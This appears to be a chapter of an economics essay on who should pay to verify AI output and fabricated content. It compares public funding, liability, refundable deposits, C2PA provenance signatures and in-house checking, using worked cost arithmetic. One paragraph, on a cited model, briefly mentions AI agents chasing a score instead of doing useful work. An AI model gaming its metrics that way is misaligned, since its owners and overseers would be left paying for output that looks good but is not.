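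Walter (2026), in *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations and What Could*, proposes that filers submit the cited cases with their briefs so that software can check them on arrival. This would help with the tenth of citations that CourtListener lacks, since the filer would supply the text. But the filer would have to pay to obtain those cases, and may be the person least able to do so. The software would also still need an independent copy for comparison, because a filer can submit an invented decision, as LoDuca did.

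## Four proposals for who should pay

Walter's rule would make the person who files a brief pay for part of the court's checking. Other proposals would charge taxpayers, the people who deploy or submit AI output, or everyone who wants an item read. A useful test for all of them is the earlier fabricator, who spends 50 cents on an item and has a one-in-ten chance of collecting $200. The expected profit on one attempt is:

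chance of success × payoff − production cost − chance of failure × loss on failure

That comes to $19.50 when failure costs nothing. The table shows which part of the calculation each proposal changes, and how much that part must change before the attempt is no longer profitable.

| Proposal | What it changes | Where the attempt stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| Public money for shared checking | Chance of success | Below 1 in 400 |
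| Liability | Loss on failure | $22 if everyone caught pays, $217 if one in ten does |
| Refundable deposit | Loss on failure, collected in advance | $22 |
| Evidence or proof of origin | Production cost | $20 an attempt |

### Public money for shared checking

Catalini and colleagues start by assuming that knowledge of how AI systems fail is useful to many others besides the firm that paid for it. If a hospital finds that its software misreads one kind of scan, telling other hospitals would help them avoid the same mistake but would earn it nothing. Hospitals therefore look for fewer failures than would be worthwhile for hospitals as a whole.

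Their second premise is that a collection of rare failures and recorded outcomes has strong features of a *natural monopoly*, a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply than several. If ten firms each spend $100,000 compiling the same 1,000 failures, together they spend $1 million on a collection that one firm could have made for $100,000. A firm that owns such a collection also has a reason to keep it private. In their formula, the cost of verification is divided by a factor that grows with the checker's records of past cases. If that factor is 4, the firm pays $50 for a check that costs a newcomer $200.

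One proposal is that governments should pay for certified data sets, registries of outcomes and standard tests, and should require firms in critical sectors to keep audit records in compatible formats. Governments would also subsidise independent auditors who publish the faults they find. The public data sets and registries would only be as reliable as their entries, so somebody would have to check those too.

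*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) casts doubt on the idea that firms always buy too little checking. In its model, owners decide how much AI capacity to buy and how much to spend on making sure their AI agents do useful work instead of chasing a score. When all owners check more, useful output grows and wages rise, so each owner earns less than expected. Unless the firms share a common risk, a small coordinated cut in checking would raise welfare. Moving some money from AI capacity to checking would still help. But the owners in this model check their own agents, while the argument for public money depends on records that strangers can reuse.

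The European Union already pays for some shared checking. In April 2025 it opened a €5 million call for proposals (European Commission, *Commission Launches €5 Million Call to Strengthen European Fact-Checking Network*, 2025). The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN) won the grant with seven partners, and over 30 months it will pass on more than 60% of the money to fact-checking organisations (EFCSN, 2026). The project also includes protection for fact-checkers who face lawsuits or attacks, and a common database. Organisations that win database grants supply the full text of their fact-checks from September 7, 2026 (EFCSN).

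Sixty percent of the grant is €3 million, or €1.2 million a year. García‐Gordillo, Rivas‐de‐Roca and de‐Lima‐Santos (2025), in *The Fact‐Checking Initiatives in the EU*, counted 74 fact-checkers in the EU. An equal split would give each about €16,000 a year, less than a tenth of the $250,000 budget assumed earlier for a typical project. The grant could not replace Meta's money if the company extended its American withdrawal to Europe. The European Commission has also put about €5 million into AI-CODE, which builds AI tools for media professionals, and €4.9 million into AI4Debunk, which builds them for the public.

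A shared database hurts a fabricator who reuses the same item. A fake photo sent to ten sellers earns $200 on average if the sellers don't talk to each other, but about $22 if the first seller to catch it warns the rest. But a new photo costs only 50 cents, so the fabricator can make one for each seller and still earn $19.50 an attempt. A shared record of people would work better. Someone who is banned everywhere after one failure also makes about $22 before the ban, so cheating is no longer profitable once a new identity costs more than that. At curl, however, banned people could open new accounts for free.

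The main objection to public funding is that a government can pressure checkers who examine its claims. Of the 74 fact-checkers that García‐Gordillo and colleagues counted, 18 were public, and many private ones also take public money. Under the EFCSN's *Code of Standards*, members must be politically independent and may not employ anyone with a salaried government post. They must also list their public funders online and explain how they protect their editorial independence. According to the code, nobody at the network has the power to verify these statements, so the network relies on sanctions if one is found to be false.

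The European grant has one more layer of protection because the network, not the Commission, distributes the money to newsrooms. But the Commission still decides whether there will be another grant, so fact-checkers who hope for one may go easy on it. The project is also meant to serve the Commission's political programme, the European Democracy Shield. Croatia was the first member state to try a large public investment in fact-checking, and Nenadić and Grbeša propose integrity rules for such cases in *Towards a Code of professional integrity for European fact-checkers and OSINT organisations*.

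Russia is the extreme case. In April 2025 its foreign ministry's spokeswoman announced a Global Fact-Checking Network, whose founders include the state news agency TASS. Euronews (2025) calls it a Kremlin-backed disinformation tool and says its name's resemblance to that of the International Fact-Checking Network is no coincidence. Governments can also do harm by withdrawing support. When the United States abruptly shut down its aid agency USAID, fact-checkers in Eastern Europe, Africa, Latin America and Asia lost support at once, according to an email from the International Fact-Checking Network. A multi-year budget would soften such a shock, but fact-checkers would still be tempted to please the funder.

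### Liability for whoever deploys or submits

The argument for liability is that firms would check more if they had to pay for all the damage their AI output does. The firm that skipped a $15 check in the earlier example would buy it once its share of the damage passed 37.5%. But the effect depends a great deal on who can sue. If only one injured client in four sues and wins, the firm pays for 25% of the damage and still skips the check.

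The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so an injured person can claim from the manufacturer without proving carelessness. Only individuals, not companies, can claim, purely financial losses aren't covered, and information doesn't count as a product. A shop owner who loses $5,000 because of a chatbot's flawed supply contract would have to rely on other law, such as contract or negligence.

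Volunteers who write free software outside any commercial activity are exempt from liability. A manufacturer that builds their code into a commercial product can still be liable for the damage that its defects cause. This gives a European phone maker that ships curl a reason to help pay for checking it, at least for flaws that could injure people or destroy their private data.

English law places more responsibility on the business that uses the AI. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, published a legal statement on harm from AI. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*, a business can't avoid responsibility simply because a chatbot produced the false information, but developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harm. Professionals may be liable for using AI carelessly, or for not using it when a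 competent colleague would have. The statement covers negligent misstatement, deceit and defamation (5RB), the most likely grounds for a claim by someone harmed by false text. The law firm Stevens & Bolton points out that the statement isn't binding.

Since January 1, 2026 (EPIC), the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly at fault. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", and the bill creates no new right to sue.

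Air Canada had tried a similar excuse in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), after its chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected it and awarded the passenger about C$812, including interest and fees. The claim was worth bringing because the tribunal handles small disputes cheaply. Where a lawyer costs $300 an hour, a customer who lost $27 has little reason to sue. A company whose chatbot costs 1,000 customers $27 each may therefore never be held responsible for the $27,000 total, unless a regulator steps in or the customers can sue as a group.

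California's SB 574 would make lawyers disclose their use of generative AI in court documents and ensure that the result is accurate (California Courts' *Use AI?* (2026)). The bill passed the Assembly 75–0 and the Senate 40–0, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* (2026), and went to the governor at the end of August. These requirements wouldn't apply to people without a lawyer, who account for most of the American cases with invented citations.

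The liability proposal is weakest for small users. Suppose a bookkeeper who works alone has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of passing on an AI error that costs a client $500,000. The expected annual loss is only $500, but the bookkeeper could never pay the claim, so the client would bear most of the loss. A $700 insurance policy would get the client paid. But unless the insurer could cheaply tell careful customers from careless ones, the policy would not encourage the bookkeeper to check AI output. Insurers' new AI exclusions suggest that telling them apart is hard.

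Catalini and colleagues would make insurance or capital reserves compulsory for commercial AI agents above a certain level of autonomy, in proportion to the agents' scale and potential harm. The rule probably wouldn't apply to the bookkeeper, which would leave the client uninsured. They concede that private insurers may be unable to cover the system-wide effects of the most advanced AI. Even for smaller risks, they think regulators must first require standard incident reports and auditable records, because insurers can't set a price without data. They want public money to provide some of that data, so their insurance market would need shared checking first.

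Liability does little against a fabricator unless someone can identify them, which took a police investigation in the case of the faked crab claim. It works much better against law firms and airlines, which are easy to find and have something to lose.

### A price at the door

A checker who requires a deposit collects the penalty in advance, so nobody has to find the fabricator afterwards. Suppose each submission requires a $25 deposit, which the checker returns unless they find that the item is fabricated. The fabricator loses the deposit nine times in ten, or $22.50 on average, against expected winnings of $20. The fabricator now loses an average of $2.50 per attempt, or $3 including the cost of production.

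The refund has to depend on whether a paper is honest, not whether it is accepted. NeurIPS rejects about three papers in four, so honest authors would lose an average of about $19 per paper if the conference kept the deposit on every rejected one. The right deposit depends on how good the checking is. These are the amounts needed with a $200 payoff, ignoring production cost.

| Chance that a fabrication gets through | Deposit needed |
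|---|---|
| 1% | $2 |
| 10% | $22 |
| 25% | $67 |
| 50% | $200 |

A checker with 90% recall who looks at only one item in five catches 18% of fabrications and would need to ask for a deposit of about $911. So the deposit doesn't replace checking, although it can help pay for it. In the earlier example of 100 items, 70 of them fabricated, a checker with 90% recall would keep 63 deposits worth $1,575, enough to cover the $1,500 cost of the checks. Once fabricators give up, this income disappears, but checking the 30 honest items costs only $450.

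A $25 deposit also puts off some honest people. The person with $80 in savings would have $5 left after paying three at once. At a false alarm rate of 2%, the average honest person loses only 50 cents, but someone who can't afford to lose $25 may still not risk it. Others have no card that works across borders. The deposit doesn't put off people who sincerely believe what a chatbot has told them, because they expect to get the money back.

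Suppose the deposit drives away 65 of the 70 fabricators and six of the 30 honest people. The checker then examines 29 items for $435, or about $18 per honest item instead of $50. The honest share of submissions rises from 30% to 83%, but the number of honest items falls from 30 to 24. A magazine might accept that trade, but a court shouldn't, because the six honest people deterred may have had good claims.

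Waivers like those for the federal courts' filing fee can bring the six back. But a fabricator can also ask for a waiver and go back to making $19.50 an attempt. If applying takes an hour that the fabricator values at $20, the profit disappears, but honest applicants have to spend an hour applying too.

A better condition might be to let each person with a waiver have only one undecided submission at a time. This barely affects most honest people, since few of them send ten claims at once, and it stops anyone from submitting in bulk under one name. However, it requires applicants to show who they are. The submission caps that some conferences use have the same limitation. If each attempt earns $19.50, a fabricator under a cap of five makes $97.50 per identity and can continue with a cheap supply of identities.

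### Evidence attached by the producer

The producer of an honest item usually already has the evidence for it, while a checker has to do far more work to reconstruct that evidence later, so it seems sensible to make producers attach it. The Montana judge's demand for printed cases and Ma's blueprints apply this idea to text. For photos, video and sound, the best-known version is the C2PA standard, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC.

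A camera that follows the standard attaches a record to each picture, which may include the device and the time. It then computes a *hash*, a short string of characters that will almost certainly change if anyone alters the picture, and signs the record and the hash with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and a certificate from a recognised issuer links that key to a manufacturer, publisher or other signer. An editing program can add its own signed entry to record later changes. A computer can check the signatures in a fraction of a second.

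A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the picture shows what its caption claims. For example, a signing camera pointed at a screen will produce a valid signature on a photo of an AI-generated image. The entries in the record are also only the signer's statements, and a thief with the key could sign anything.

A missing signature proves even less, because most older devices don't sign their pictures and many websites strip the record when someone uploads a file. Signatures may be most reliable when an AI image generator uses them to mark its own output as AI-made. This helps honest users label their pictures, but it doesn't stop dishonest users, who can remove the signature by taking a screenshot.

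Signatures make a picture more expensive to fake. But if photographing a screen convincingly takes ten minutes of work worth $5, an attempt still earns about $14.50. Signatures deter fabricators only if faking a signed picture costs more than $20, for example because the camera also records depth and can distinguish a flat screen from eight live crabs. Depth recording would also make honest customers' phones more expensive.

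A seller who insists on signed photos refuses honest buyers with older phones. A gentler rule would pay signed claims at once and check the rest, but honest buyers whose phones can't sign would then face more suspicion, although they have done nothing differently. Suppose 90 of 100 claims are honest, 27 of the honest buyers have phones that can sign, and none of the ten cheats fakes a signature. The unsigned pile then holds 63 honest claims and ten fraudulent ones, so the fraudulent share rises from 10% to almost 14%. If the seller stops looking at signed claims, cheats will soon find it worth spending $5 to fake one.

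Signatures on text prove even less about whether it is true. LoDuca, for example, signed a brief full of invented cases. Signatures can show that the same person wrote several articles, which would have helped the editor who found Margaux Blanchard's name pasted over other people's work. Catalini and colleagues see more value in this continuity, because a good history becomes hard to fake if people sign their decisions over many years and nobody can alter the record afterwards. Newcomers have no such history, so they would face the same disadvantage as beginners on Freelancer.com.

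### The case for checking in-house

All these proposals assume that somebody outside the organisation can help do the checking or pay for it. Hua (2026), in *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing*, argues that firms should do the checking themselves. Hua relies on the economist Oliver Williamson's theory that firms tend to do work themselves, rather than buy it, when it needs knowledge that is of little use elsewhere, when nobody can foresee what will go wrong well enough to write it into a contract, and when the work recurs often.

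According to Hua, checking AI output meets all three conditions in fields such as medicine, law and finance. A generic reviewer lacks the context to notice a wrong dose, nobody can list in advance every way a model might make something up, and a hospital produces AI-drafted notes all day. Hua adds that hospitals have created oversight roles for doctors and that software teams have added review stages.

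*Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) distinguishes output that is hard to check only because nobody has built the tools yet from output that is hard to check because the judgment itself is difficult, as in clinical or legal work. The advantage of keeping all the work within one organization should shrink in the first case as the tools improve, but it should last in the second. One database can tell every law firm whether a cited case exists, but whether the case helps a particular client depends on facts that only the client's lawyer may know.

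The in-house argument also works much better for large organisations. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) gives the condition for legal work. A firm saves money by doing a category of work itself when its yearly volume is at least:

fixed yearly cost / (outside price per item − own cost per item)

Suppose a trained checker and the necessary software cost a firm $30,000 a year, and each check costs $75 outside the firm or $15 inside. The firm would need to check 500 items a year to break even on its own checker. A company with 5,000 items would save $270,000 a year by checking them in-house. A shop with 50 would spend $30,750 in-house, against $3,750 outside. AI could move the threshold either way. If better software cut the fixed cost to $6,000, the threshold would drop to 100 items. If outside checkers then used AI too and charged $27, it would return to 500.

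Hua's medical example follows the same pattern. After the University of California, San Francisco's health system introduced AI note-taking, the doctors who adopted it were mainly busy specialists, who could check notes in batches. Doctors with fewer patients could not spread the cost of checking over enough notes, and fewer of them kept using the tool. In-house checking also does little for people who have no contract with the firm, since the firm may lose nothing from an error that hurts only them.
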